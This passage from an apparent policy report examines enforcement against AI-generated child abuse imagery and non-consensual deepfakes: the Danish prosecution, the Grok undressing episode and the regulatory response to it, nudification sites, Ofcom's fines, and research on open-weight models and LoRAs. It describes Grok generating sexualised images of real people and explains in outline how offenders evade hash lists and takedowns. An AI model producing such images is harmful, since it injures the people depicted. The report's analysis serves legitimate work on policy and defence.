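One of the people arrested lived in Banja Luka, Bosnia and Herzegovina. According to the Council of Europe's *Denmark, Bosnia and Herzegovina and others*, local police identified him after Europol sent them information, and found that he had used the site and paid for his subscription through PayPal. They seized evidence in searches and prepared to refer him to the district prosecutor. The Council says the police needed production orders to get the account and payment data, but it seems to have inferred this from the law, as with the Albanian arrest in the Kidflix case.

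Payment records were stronger evidence here than in Operation Ore, because this man sold his own pictures rather than access to other people's websites. A buyer could still say he had not known what he was paying for, especially as the seller told the court he had become more discreet about the site's contents over time. Files on the buyer's devices would usually show whether he had known, so the searches were as important as the payment records.

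### The Danish judgment and the gap in national laws

The seller admitted making and distributing the pictures but argued that this was not a crime because the children did not exist. The district court disagreed. Denmark had extended its law to fictitious material in 2003 to carry out the UN's Optional Protocol and an EU decision, and the court held that the test was whether the pictures looked the same, or nearly the same, as photographs.

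He also said he had believed the pictures were legal, partly because of two Wikipedia articles. The court noted that both articles were about cartoons. It also read his chat messages, in which he had written in April 2023 that he didn't think Danish police would care, and in July that "in 12 months i'm in jail anyway". The judges concluded that he had at least seen the risk and accepted it. They gave no credit for his claim that he wanted to keep paedophiles away from real abuse material, since there was no evidence that synthetic pictures have that effect.

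In January 2025 the court sentenced him to 15 months, of which he had to serve three, plus 200 hours of community service. The sentence was lenient largely because prosecutors could not show that anyone had trained the AI models on real abuse material. In June the high court raised it to 18 months and, by five votes to one, suspended none of it. The Supreme Court upheld that sentence on 15 October 2026, as B.T.'s *Højesteret straffer kunstigt overgrebsmateriale med børn som rigtige billeder* (2026) reports. It held that courts sentencing someone for possessing or distributing such material should not consider whether the people shown are presumably fictional. Future defendants in Denmark will therefore find it harder to argue for leniency on the ground that no child was involved.

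(Europol dated the man's arrest to November 2024. The court records put the search on 15 November 2023. Prosecutors filed the indictment a year later, which may explain the mistake.)

Europol said that the lack of national legislation had made the case "exceptionally challenging for investigators", and Riehle (2025) repeats the point in *Hit against AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*. Danish police could send 19 countries a list of buyers, but officers in any country that punished only pictures of real children would have been unable to act on the names and addresses.

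Danish law had covered the material for 20 years, and New Zealand's police had no doubt that theirs did too, so "lack" is too strong a word for several of the countries involved. But hardly anyone had tested these laws against AI. When the other forces made their arrests in February 2025, the only Danish ruling was seven weeks old and under appeal, and it took another 20 months to become final. Meanwhile, a bill in Folketinget, the Danish parliament, proposed to name computer-generated material expressly, as Save the Children's Danish branch had suggested. The law has moved the other way in the United States, where an appeals court ruled in August 2026 that the constitution protects possession at home of AI images that show no particular child, according to PACT's *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM is Constitutionally*.

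It is unclear how many of the 248 buyers who were not arrested avoided arrest because of a gap in the law. Some police forces may have had too little evidence or put cases with real victims first.

### Grok

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, and built into his social network, X. In late December 2025 X launched a feature for altering images and videos, and users found that Grok would undress people in photographs that others had posted. Grok replied in public, so the results spread on X. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, of which roughly 23,000 appeared to show children. That estimate includes pictures of people in swimwear, and the group did not check whether the people shown had consented.

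Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like*, an essay published in a law and policy journal after the India AI summit in February 2026, lists most of the early responses:

| Authority | Action |
|---|---|
| Indonesia and Malaysia | Blocked Grok |
| United Kingdom | Ofcom, the communications regulator, investigated X |
| France | Widened an existing inquiry and raided X's Paris offices |
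| India | Demanded compliance reports |
| Brazil | Chief prosecutor gave X five days to stop the images or face legal action |
| European Commission | Ordered X to preserve its internal documents about Grok |
| California | Attorney general sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter |
| US senators | Asked Apple and Google to remove X from their app stores |

Ofcom, the British regulator, contacted X on 5 January 2026 and gave it until 9 January to explain itself. xAI also replied to Ofcom on 9 January, the day X limited image generation by the Grok account to paying users. Ofcom was not satisfied with the explanation and opened a formal investigation on 12 January, as Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* recounts.

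On 14 January X announced that it had blocked all users worldwide from using the Grok account to edit pictures of real people into revealing clothes. It also said it would stop users from generating such pictures in countries where doing so was illegal. Ofcom called the changes a "welcome development" the next day but continued its investigation, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*. Indonesia and Malaysia lifted their blocks within about three weeks.

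### Whether shared machinery would have helped

An essay in Just Security argues that the response failed because of "infrastructure rather than political will". Governments cared and reacted within days, but each followed its own law and timetable, and none could bind the others. Indonesia, for example, could block Grok only in Indonesia, so xAI could do the minimum in each country and keep serving users elsewhere. The essay calls this an easy case, since no country protects CSAM as free expression, and predicts worse results when governments disagree. It proposes a rapid-response network and agreements to notify other countries of such incidents.

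The speed of the change counts against part of this argument. X altered its product nine days after Ofcom's first message and about three weeks after the feature appeared, without any treaty or new network. That is very fast for cross-border enforcement. A mutual legal assistance request would still have been at an early stage. The change could happen quickly because Grok is a hosted model, which its owner could alter for all users at once. Uncoordinated pressure was enough to persuade the owner to do so.

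The governments would also have gained little from telling one another sooner, because the images were on a public website and in newspapers around the world. They lacked power over an unwilling company. Under the proposed agreements each country would still act within its domestic capabilities, so Indonesia would have had no more power over xAI than before. California had more power than the essay suggests when it calls the state "one voice among many", because xAI had its headquarters there and the state's attorney general could take the company to a court whose orders it would have to obey.

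Nine days was still slow given how many images the tool was producing. Grok produced three million images in 11 days, or about 270,000 a day. Nobody knows whether a coordinated demand would have brought the change forward, but at that rate, making it three days earlier would have prevented roughly 800,000 images.

Just Security is right about the second half of X's announcement. Restrictions that depend on local law leave users in permissive countries with the old product, and the people in the photographs may live anywhere. A shared standard would help, but agreeing on one would be harder than the essay suggests. Pictures that appeared to show children made up less than 1% of the estimated total. Most of the rest showed adults, often in bikinis or underwear, and national laws on such images differ.

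It is also unclear which form of pressure worked, and how much Ofcom contributed to the result. In the same fortnight, two countries blocked the service, several more threatened fines or prosecution, and senators appealed to the app stores.

### Where the Grok cases stand

The fix was incomplete. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported in June that an investigation had found sexualised deepfakes still on xAI's platform. The formal cases have progressed much more slowly than the product changed.

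Ofcom's investigation into X was still open in October. *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* initially covered X's duties on illegal content and its duties to protect children from harmful material. On 14 October, the regulator narrowed it to illegal content, complaints and reporting, according to Digital Policy Alert. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue.

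The British law covers search engines, pornography sites and services where users share content with one another, but many chatbots fall partly or entirely outside it, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*. Ofcom could investigate X because Grok's pictures appeared on a social network. If the same model had been available only as a private app, the regulator might have had no case, although the harm to the people in the pictures could have been much the same.

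Canada's federal privacy commissioner reached a conclusion sooner, deciding in June that Grok had broken privacy law by enabling non-consensual deepfakes, as Mullick (2026) reports in *Canada says xAI's Grok broke privacy law over Deepfake images*. Privacy law suits this kind of case fairly well because it concerns what a company did with somebody's photograph, so a regulator does not have to decide whether the result was obscene. But the commissioner has no general power to fine, so enforcing the finding depends on the company's cooperation or a later court case.

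In the United States, Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, on 23 November 2026 (Scripps News, *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity*, 2026). Both states accuse the companies of misleading consumers about safeguards, according to *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026). Oregon also argues that offering Grok without adequate safeguards was itself an unlawful trade practice, which is close to a provider rule based on ordinary consumer law. The states may have chosen this approach because a federal statute, Section 230, shields websites from liability for what their users post, and courts have not settled whether it protects a company whose own model makes the picture.

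The allegations are unproven. According to Dupré (2026) in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*, Virginia says the company saw a market opportunity in allowing explicit deepfakes, and X responded with a long statement about protecting children. If the states win the two cases, they can collect from the company anywhere in the country, whereas a British or Canadian regulator would have to look for assets within its own borders.

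Victims have also sued. Dupré describes a case brought by three teenagers in Tennessee, one of whom says that abusers made illegal images from her school yearbook and homecoming photographs. In July 2026 xAI itself sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children, as Moon (2026) reports in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*. The company had an obvious interest in blaming a user.

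### "Nudification" services run from abroad

Many "nudification" sites are harder for authorities to reach than Grok, which had a famous owner with offices in Paris. These sites have unidentified owners, companies registered on islands and customers in many countries. Authorities have tried several ways to reach them.

San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 such sites in August 2024 under California's unfair competition law. The sites had received more than 200 million visits in six months, and some of the defendants were in Europe. By June 2025, about ten of the sites had gone offline or stopped serving California, and one American operator, Briver LLC, had agreed to pay $100,000 and stay out of the business. This was a good result for a city government, but a site that blocks California can still serve users elsewhere, and users in California can get round the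 block with a VPN.

Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, had similar success with a British company whose services attracted about 100,000 Australians a month. It issued a formal warning in September 2025, and by late November the company had withdrawn from Australia. eSafety acted against the company directly, without any help from the British police. The company was known, had an address in a country with working courts, and faced a fine of up to A$49.5 million, so leaving a modest market was its cheapest option.

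In Britain, Ofcom fined another operator, Itai Tech, £50,000 in November 2025. The fine was for failing to check visitors' ages, because Ofcom had no general rule against undressing people in photographs. The company had already blocked British visitors. Such a block can be lifted in an afternoon, and Griffiths (2026), Ofcom's director for online safety, complains about this in *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a House of Lords committee. Ofcom can ask a court to cut a site off from its payments, advertising or British visitors only while the site is breaking the rules. An operator that withdraws in time therefore avoids such an order and can return later.

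ClothOff, one of the best-known services, has been much harder to reach. In October 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company behind it, which is registered in the British Virgin Islands, to stop processing Italians' data. That month a teenager in New Jersey sued the company over images a classmate had made of her. Her lawyers believed the people running it lived in Belarus, and they had to find someone to serve with the lawsuit before they could argue about the images. A court can award damages against a defendant who never appears, but she could collect them only if her lawyers found the defendant's money in a country that would help enforce the judgment.

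Platforms can act without finding the owner. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group, identified about 100 "nudification" listings in the Apple and Google app stores. Each company removed roughly 30 apps within days, without needing a court order. Both already had rules against such apps, but had taken a share of their revenue until they received a complaint.

Meta's record is similarly mixed. In June 2025 it sued Joy Timeline, a Hong Kong company, for repeatedly advertising its CrushAI apps on Facebook and Instagram after Meta had removed the adverts. Researchers had found that about 90% of visitors to CrushAI's websites came from those two networks, so the business Meta was suing had grown through advertising on Meta's own platforms. The figure also suggests that an intermediary can do a lot without a court. If Meta had kept the adverts out from the start,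 most of those visitors might never have arrived.

Regulators are beginning to put more of this work on platforms. In September 2026, Ofcom (2026) warned technology firms that they had weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes. The duty falls on companies that Ofcom can usually find, and it limits what an offshore site's customers can do with the images it produces. Those customers can still make an image and show it to a classmate on a phone.

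Action against operators therefore worked where they had a known address or something to lose, as Briver and the British company did. App stores and advertising networks got quicker results against anonymous owners. The number of sites still open after the EU's ban took effect shows that neither approach has eliminated the market.

### Ofcom and 4chan

Ofcom's dispute with 4chan, an American message board where people post anonymously, shows what can happen when a provider's home state rejects the rule itself, although 4chan is not an AI service. The Online Safety Act covers any site with a significant number of British users, wherever its owner lives, and requires it to assess the risk of illegal content and answer Ofcom's questions. 4chan did neither. Ofcom opened an investigation in June 2025 and fined the site £20,000 in October, plus £100 a day for up to 60 days. In March 2026 it added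 £450,000 for a lack of age checks and smaller sums for other breaches.

4chan's lawyers said the company would not pay. 4chan and the forum Kiwi Farms had already sued Ofcom in a federal court in Washington in August 2025, asking the judge to declare that the British demands had no force in the United States. 4chan argues that it breaks no American law, has no staff or property in Britain, and publishes speech that the US constitution protects. Ofcom claimed immunity from the suit as part of a foreign state.

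The American government has taken a similar view to 4chan's. Also in August 2025, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission wrote to more than a dozen technology companies, warning that they might break American law if they weakened Americans' privacy or free speech to satisfy foreign laws, including the Online Safety Act. The recipients included Apple, Amazon, Cloudflare and GoDaddy, on which many websites depend. A regulator that cannot reach an operator would normally turn to firms like these, and the letter gives those firms a reason to hesitate before helping.

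American courts have also long refused to collect other countries' fines and penalties, and no treaty would make them collect this one. The two countries disagree about whether a website must complete a risk assessment and check its readers' ages. But they agree that CSAM is a crime, so if somebody posts it on 4chan, American police can investigate as they would on any other site.

People who sympathise with 4chan ask what would happen if every country could fine foreign websites. A Russian or Saudi regulator could fine an American or British site for not removing criticism of its government, and most people in Britain would be glad if nobody paid. Ofcom's defenders answer that a country may set conditions for services that reach its children, and that operators who dislike them can block British visitors. Both points seem right, and both imply that in practice Britain can control what enters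 Britain and little else.

Ofcom's accounts show that 4chan is not the only provider with unpaid fines. By 6 October 2026 Ofcom had issued 31 fines totalling over £7 million to 11 providers, and two providers had paid a total of £135,000, or less than 2%. Griffiths explains that some providers have deliberately registered in places that publish little about a company's owners. Even when Ofcom finds the owner, a foreign court may not recognise a British judgment. The share paid should rise, because Ofcom began with small, risky and mostly foreign sites, and larger firms have British assets that bailiffs can seize. X, for one, still deals with Ofcom, which reported in October that it had received X's first quarterly report on how it handles suspected hate and terror content (Ofcom, 2026).

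Britain can still act at home through court orders against payment firms, advertisers and internet providers. Griffiths wants Parliament to allow such orders for an unpaid fine alone, and to let one order cover copies of a site at new addresses. He concedes that any court process will not be particularly quick. Critics would say it should not be quick, because blocking a website also cuts off its lawful users.

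### Speed, reach and penalty

| Route | Time to a visible effect | Reach | Penalty so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police, in Operation Cumberland | A few months to the seller's arrest, 15 more to the buyers' | One seller, 25 of 273 buyers | 18 months in prison for the seller |
| Regulators, against Grok | Nine days from Ofcom's first contact | Editing on X worldwide, other limits by country | No fine from Ofcom |
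| City attorney, against 16 sites | About ten months | About ten sites, some closed only to Californians | $100,000 from one operator |
| App stores | Days | About 60 apps, no websites | Lost sales |
| Ofcom, against 4chan | 4chan refused to comply | Measures inside Britain | Fines it said it would not pay |

The quickest actions carried the lightest penalties. X and the app stores could act in days because they were changing their own products and didn't have to prove anything first. The Danish case took nearly three years from arrest to final judgment, but it ended with a man in prison and a precedent that other Danish courts must follow. Some of this difference in speed is justified, because briefly removing an app by mistake does much less harm than a wrongful conviction.

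Penalties also bear little relation to the amount of harm. The man in Randers made about 36,000 pictures and was sentenced to 18 months. Grok made perhaps 80 times as many in 11 days, and its owner had paid Ofcom nothing 11 months later. The comparison is a little unfair, because the man intended to make abuse images while X is accused of failing to prevent them, and most of Grok's pictures were of adults. But a company deciding whether to release a similar feature next year will notice that only the man was punished.

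Only the police were able to act against someone running a model on his own computer, and they could do so because he sold what he made. Regulators and app stores could not act until there was a company or a product. If a service has customers, an authority could use these routes together, asking app stores and payment firms to act in the first week while police preserve the customer records for a criminal case. The police would need to secure those records before the payment account is closed, because an operator who loses it may soon delete his server, including the list of buyers.

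## Technical studies: what can be enforced once a model is public

The man in Randers made his pictures with programs on his own computer, and police found him because he sold the pictures. AI researchers have looked for ways to stop people like him before anyone sells or posts a picture. Their evidence is mostly indirect, because nobody can watch what people do with a model at home and most researchers cannot legally make or view the material.

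### What changes after a download

Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, no provider can log what people do with it. A copy may still refuse some requests, but its owner can change how it behaves, including what it refuses. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that a developer can stop offering the download but can't recall existing copies, which keep working and can be passed on.

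Companies can still see some users of open-weight models, because those users rent computing power or use a website that runs the model for them. But by 2024, many image models were small enough to run on an iPhone or a MacBook.

Much of the misuse involves a model that somebody has tuned further, often with a LoRA, a small add-on file that changes what a larger model produces. Many LoRAs are lawful. IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) reports that an ordinary home computer can make one. In December 2025 the charity's analysts found 202 models on a single dark-web forum, including some that imitate children whom police have already identified as victims. One of those victims is now in her twenties, and the analysts have found free models that offenders trained on images of her childhood abuse. A hotline can ask a host to delete an old photograph of her, but anyone who has one of these models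 can keep making new images offline.

### What researchers have counted

The IWF's analysts assess each image or video against British law. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* reports that they counted 8,029 realistic AI-generated items in 2025, from 491 reports. It also gives a two-year total of 15,036, which implies about 7,000 in 2024. The total rose by only about 15%, while videos went from 13 to 3,443 and still images fell by roughly a third.

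The number of still images then rose again. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the analysts counted 6,310 in the first half of 2026, 40% more than the 4,512 they found in all of 2025. That comparison overstates the growth because 2025 was a low year for still images. The half-year figure is slightly below the total for 2024, although at the same pace 2026 would end with about 12,600.

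The IWF says its totals depend partly on where its analysts look. The analysts also noticed that offenders immediately began using several open-weight video models released in 2025, which may explain the jump in videos. The timing fits this explanation, but none of these figures shows which model made which video.

The claim that most AI-generated abuse material comes from open-weight models also calls for caution, because nobody has published a percentage. Kale and colleagues state it in their conclusion without giving a figure, and the IWF calls such models offenders' "tool of choice" based on its analysts' experience. Both groups know the field well and are probably right.

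The search and booter studies left open whether offenders choose private models because hosted ones refuse their requests or because they fear the police. The IWF observed that members of some dark-web forums advise one another against cloud services, and that some forums ban people who try to use them, because a company could keep records and trace the user. Fear of being traced clearly matters to these offenders, but they are unusually careful. The people who asked Grok to undress strangers in public replies were much less worried about records.

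Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, counted models as well as videos. They chose ten families of open-weight video models, each downloaded more than 10,000 times in a month from Hugging Face, a large site for sharing AI models. They searched for each family by name on six Reddit forums, on Civitai (a site where many people share models for making sexual content) and on an archive of Civitai's models. They compared each family's share of the sexual results with its share of the other results.

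One model family, from the Chinese company Alibaba, accounted for 62% of the sexual models on Civitai and the archive and 41% of the others. It also accounted for 94% of the sexual videos on Civitai and 91% of the other videos there, so much of its dominance probably reflects general popularity. The count uses all sexual content, much of it presumably lawful pornography, as a stand-in for images made without consent, and does not directly measure CSAM.

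Reports from victims are useful because they include pictures from private models. A British service that helps children get sexual images of themselves removed had received 420 reports of faked or altered pictures by early October 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році* (2026). Kale and colleagues cite a survey in which one in 17 American teenagers said somebody had made a fake nude of them. But victims seldom know which model made a picture, so these figures can't show how much of the harm comes from open-weight models.

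### The developer's training data and release terms

A developer can make a model less useful for abuse by leaving sexual images out of its training data. The best evidence comes from three generations of Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model from the British company Stability AI. The company trained the first on largely unfiltered web images, which later turned out to include CSAM. It filtered adult content out of the second, and did not disclose what it did for the third. Kamachee and colleagues counted what people on Civitai had made with each:

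| Version | Search hits for sexual images | Sexual models | Sexual models per 100 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.x, 2022 | 179,345+ | 37,075 | 49 |
| 2.x, from November 2022 | 128 | 186 | 20 |
| XL, 2023 | 300,000+ | 19,015 | 69 |

The drop in the second row is very large, but the last column implies that the number of lawful models fell almost as much, from about 75,000 to fewer than 1,000. People hardly used version 2 for anything. Filtering may also have caused this low overall use, since some Reddit users said the community had abandoned the model because it could not make sexual images. Changes in the model's design may also have put people off.

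The example supports filtering, but it also shows why a company might avoid it. Stability AI lost users, and Kamachee and colleagues think it went back to training on sexual content for the next version. Offenders could keep using version 1, so they did not need to defeat the filter.

Removing known abuse images from the training data is a more modest step. The IWF offers developers a list of more than three million fingerprints for this purpose. Removing them would keep those victims' images out of the model, but the model might still be able to produce CSAM, because image models can combine things they have learned separately. Kale and colleagues showed this with harmless substitutes. They trained models on pictures of blonde people and pictures of people in glasses, with no picture showing both, and the models could still produce blonde people in glasses. In a similar experiment they cite,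 a model could put glasses on children even after researchers had removed 94% of the pictures of children from its training data.

Nobody knows how closely such substitutes resemble the real case, because testing this directly would be a crime in most places. The same difficulty recurs throughout the 15 open problems that Kale and colleagues set out. Their paper is a research agenda, so it reports few measurements apart from the experiment with glasses. The problems include whether removing 99.9% of harmful training data would be enough, how to check thousands of models automatically, and how to erase a concept from a finished model. The paper lists what makes each problem hard, such as the lack of lawful data, offenders who adapt, or the strain on staff who must view the material.

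They consider resistance to retraining one of the most urgent problems. A developer would like people to be able to tune its model for medical images or cartoons but not for abuse. In one experiment that Kamachee and colleagues cite, a model resisted up to 2,500 steps of training on sexual images and could still learn from harmless ones. Most such defences are weaker, and a determined person with enough data and computing time can probably overcome any of them, though they may still stop people with less skill or patience. Defences against CSAM are particularly difficult to build because the usual methods require training on the forbidden material.

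Developers can also set conditions on release. Five of the ten video developers forbade non-consensual sexual images in their licences, but an offender can ignore a licence without the developer ever knowing. A staged release offers more protection. The developer first provides the model as a hosted service, learns how people misuse it, improves the model and then publishes the parameters. None of the ten reported doing this.

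The developers reported little else. One technical report included one sentence about filtering sexual content, and no developer described testing what its model could do after someone fine-tuned it. Kamachee and colleagues wrote to all ten developers and received one short reply. Some developers may have done more than they published, or published it in languages other than English. Outsiders can't check safeguards that a company doesn't describe.

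Legislators can use liability to put pressure on developers. A 2025 Arkansas law lets the state's attorney general sue a developer that lacked reasonable safeguards if someone used its image technology to make a deepfake. This test is workable for open-weight models because a court can examine what the developer did before release. IWF's *AI-generated child sexual abuse* (2026) proposes a stricter standard that would require companies to test every system before release to make sure nobody could adapt it to produce CSAM. A hosted service might come close to meeting this standard, but no capable open-weight image model could meet it with current methods, so applying it literally would amount to a ban on publishing such models.

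### Model-sharing sites

Most people who want a specialised model get it from somebody else, so the sites that host these models have a good deal of influence. In May 2026 Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai and Hugging Face for terms that people often use to signal abusive content and found more than 29,000 models. Some of these will have been made for other purposes, because a name does not prove what a model was for. Mai and colleagues cite another study that found 35,000 publicly hosted models capable of making non-consensual images of particular people.

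A site can delete such models and block anyone from uploading the same files again. New models need a different method, because running a suspect model to test it could create illegal images. Researchers have developed software that estimates whether a model specialises in abuse without producing a picture. It feeds random noise into the model and bases the estimate on the pattern of how the model's internal values respond.

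Sharing sites have an advantage over messaging companies here because they handle far fewer files. Civitai said people trained 446,000 LoRAs with its service in 2024, or about 8,600 a week. If software wrongly flagged 1% of them, a few people could check the roughly 86 false alarms each week. Staff could not lawfully generate images to settle a doubtful case, so they would have to rely on the model's description, its examples and the uploader's history.

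A victim who asks for a model's removal faces the same difficulty. A woman may suspect from the model's name that somebody built it to make sexual images of her, but running it to check could create more of them. Researchers are exploring ways to compare her photograph directly with the model's parameters, but no site has a reliable method yet.

People get around the removal of a model by uploading it to another site. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of 4chan users who make fake sexual images, collected 4,216 working links to models. Publishers had labelled 1,451 of these as sexual, and 98.7% of those were on a single public archive that keeps models other sites have removed. The paper therefore recommends that sites stop harmful models before publication instead of deleting them afterwards.

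That seems right, but the figure doesn't show that deletion is useless. These links come from a community whose members help one another find such models, and someone without that help may give up when a search on a mainstream site finds nothing. The researchers could not count anyone who gave up. The concentration is also an opportunity, because if the hosting company had closed the archive, almost all the sexual models in the study would have become unavailable, at least for a while.

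### Hosting and payment firms

Payment companies can help push a platform to ban harmful models. In May 2025, under pressure from payment processors and new laws, Civitai banned models designed to imitate real people. Kamachee and colleagues report that the technology news site 404 Media called this a major blow to the makers of non-consensual pornography. Users then archived more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face, whose rules prohibited sexual images of people without their consent. Some were still there almost five months later, despite several requests to remove them.

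Pressure from payment firms worked on Civitai because the site needed to charge its customers, but it had no effect on volunteers who gave the models away. The IWF sees a similar division among people who make CSAM, who often share methods and models on the dark web but advertise pictures for sale on the ordinary web. Payment firms can make it harder to sell the pictures, although at least one seller whose advertisement the IWF quotes accepted only cryptocurrency.

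Companies that rent out computing power can act against offenders whose own machines are too slow. A service dedicated to running AI models knows which ones its customers choose, so it can refuse to run models built for abuse. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that developers and these services could monitor misuse together. A general cloud company may know only that a customer has rented a powerful computer. Offenders can avoid both kinds of company by using a smaller model at home, though the results will be slower or worse. This drawback is greater for video than for still images, so computing firms probably have more influence over video, at least until home computers improve.

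### The suspect's own device

When police seize a computer, they may find pictures, prompts, models and the files used to train the models. Mai and colleagues explain how this evidence can help distinguish a person who made a picture from one who only downloaded it, which matters where the law punishes the two differently. Some models put an invisible watermark in everything they produce. If a suspect has both such a model and a picture with its watermark, investigators have reason to think he made the picture. They would still want a saved prompt or a matching date, because somebody else could have used the same model and sent him the picture.

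Image files can also record the software and settings that produced them, and a LoRA may contain the names or captions of its training images. A caption that names a known victim would be valuable evidence. But an owner can strip this information out, which the IWF says makes the material's origin much harder to trace. Studies disagree about whether watermarks survive fine-tuning.

These clues become available only after police have a reason to search, and someone who uses a model privately may never give them one.

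### Abuse-specific models as contraband

Some legislators want to make it an offence merely to possess a model built for abuse, as it already is for abuse images. Britain's 2026 act does this. Possession laws work fairly well for images because a known picture is easy to recognise and hardly anyone has a lawful reason to keep it. Models are harder to recognise, and many people have a lawful reason to keep a general model such as Stable Diffusion.

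Suppose Spanish police seize a LoRA, learn from the seller's advertisement that he built it for abuse, and add its fingerprint to a shared list. A month later, Polish police check a suspect's laptop against the list. The fingerprint depends on the file's contents, so the check will find the LoRA even if the suspect has renamed it. But the check will miss it if somebody has altered the contents even slightly, although the model may produce the same pictures as before.

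Photographs have less of this weakness because PhotoDNA can still match resized copies. No one has yet built a dependable equivalent for models. Researchers have tried to recognise an altered model by how it responds to chosen inputs or by the patterns inside it. Mai and colleagues report that some early methods were unreliable and easy to defeat, and that newer ones need more testing. If such a method worked, police could also trace a group of LoRAs to a common source and try to get that source removed.

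Someone also has to find the files for the list. Many circulate on forums devoted to child abuse, which an ordinary AI researcher can't safely or lawfully search. Hotlines and police are better placed to find them.

Police might also be able to show that an offender trained a model on real abuse images. Tests for whether a model was trained on a particular picture are generally too unreliable for court, but Mai and colleagues find that they work better on small add-ons trained on few pictures, as many abusive LoRAs are. The tester needs to know which picture to look for, and police can use INTERPOL's database, while researchers lack those pictures. But if a test wrongly reported a match once in a million tries, checking one LoRA against the database's six million files would produce about six false matches. Investigators would do better to test only pictures of a victim whose likeness the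 model appears to produce.

Treating these models as contraband would therefore be most useful against people who keep unaltered copies of known files and sellers who advertise what their models do. It could also let police bring a charge when they find a model but no pictures, and give hosting companies a clear legal reason to delete one. It would be much less useful against someone who combines several general-purpose parts. A broader offence covering every model capable of making CSAM would apply to that person, but also to many illustrators and students who have done nothing wrong.

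### The case for open release

People who defend open release argue that a few companies should not decide alone what AI may do. Kapoor and colleagues, 25 researchers from universities, companies and non-profit groups, made this case in February 2024. They argue that if a developer publishes its model, others can adapt it to languages and purposes the developer ignored. A hospital can run it without sending patients' records to another company. Researchers can inspect it and repeat an experiment years later, whereas a company may withdraw a hosted model at any time. Smaller firms can build on it without paying to train their own. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that training Meta's Llama 2 cost about $6 million.

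Kapoor and colleagues accept that open models carry risks, but argue that critics should measure the *marginal* risk, meaning the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do with closed models, web searches or older software. If a language model explains something about a dangerous virus that is already on Wikipedia, publishing the model adds little danger. They say an assessment should identify the threat, describe the existing risk and defences, show what the open model adds, consider how easily society could respond, and state its assumptions. They checked seven studies of different kinds of misuse against this standard and found six incomplete.

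The test does not always favour openness. The researchers judged the added risk low for software that finds security flaws, partly because defenders could use the same tools. For non-consensual intimate images, they found "considerable marginal risk". People had been able to make such images in Photoshop for decades, but it took skill and time, while an open model tuned to imitate a particular person let almost anyone do it. The researchers thought it was too late to stop general image models from spreading, but they considered a crackdown on models tailored for these images "feasible and warranted". That conclusion is more persuasive because several of them worked for companies that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face.

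Later evidence mostly supports their claims about images. The forum with 202 models and the thousands of re-uploaded models are what one would expect if tailored models were the main new danger. The surge in AI-generated videos after the 2025 releases also suggests that open video models added something that image models had not, although the IWF's count can't prove the cause.

The way people apply the test has become more of a problem, because each new model looks fairly harmless when compared only with the previous one. Suppose five successive models each make abusive videos 20% easier to produce. A developer could truthfully call each step small, yet together they would make the videos about two and a half times as easy to produce. An assessor can avoid this by also comparing the new model with what was possible before any of the five came out. Kapoor and colleagues allow for different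 baselines, and they say their framework isn't enough on its own to decide whether to release a model, because it does not weigh the risks against the benefits.

Grok shows that a closed model with poor safeguards can also do a great deal of harm very quickly. In November 2025 Kamachee and colleagues found that xAI's hosted video model accounted for a smaller share of sexual content on Reddit than of other content, while two leading open model families accounted for a larger share. Within two months Grok was producing up to 7,751 sexualised images an hour. But X could correct Grok afterwards, which no developer can do with a model people have already downloaded.

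Defenders of open release also say that safeguards on new models achieve little now that unsafe ones are available. Kamachee and colleagues call this the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument and answer that extra effort still deters some people. They cite research on online piracy in which legal sales rose by 11–14% after links to pirated copies disappeared. Film pirates and people who seek out CSAM are too different for the same percentage to apply, but the warning-message trials also found that a small obstacle stops some people.

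Safeguards on new models help more if offenders want the newest model. Someone satisfied with the still images a 2022 model can make loses nothing if later developers are careful. But the IWF's analysts see offenders watching new releases closely and adopting better ones at once, and safeguards could deny those people some of the improvements. The benefit would last only until another developer published an equally good model without safeguards, so developers have less reason to add them if others don't. A rule that applied to all developers would help, but it would have to cover those in several countries, including China.

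The two camps are closer than the argument about "open" and "closed" models suggests. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a non-profit group that publishes open models, co-wrote both the 2024 defence of openness and the study of video models. The later study recommends better filtering, testing after retuning, and stricter sharing sites, rather than a ban on open-weight models. It argues that these measures could greatly reduce the abuse while leaving powerful models available. The remaining disagreement is mainly about how much of this the law should require before a developer releases a general model that is not intended to enable abuse but that some users will certainly use for it.

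## Comparison with fraud, hacking and weapons-related misuse

Most countries had laws against sexual images of children, and police who specialised in these crimes, long before AI could make such images. Other kinds of AI misuse lack some of these advantages, and the same five steps (shared offence, detection, identification of the offender, usable evidence and action) help show which ones.

### Operation First Light

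Nearly every country punishes fraud, and victims usually notice that their money is gone. INTERPOL's *Over 5,800 arrests, USD 293 million intercepted in global fraud bust* (2026) describes Operation First Light, in which police in 97 countries and territories targeted scams from January to April 2026. They arrested 5,811 people, identified 15,606 suspects and blocked 31,014 bank accounts. The criminals all relied on winning people's trust, for example by posing as a lover, supplier or police officer.

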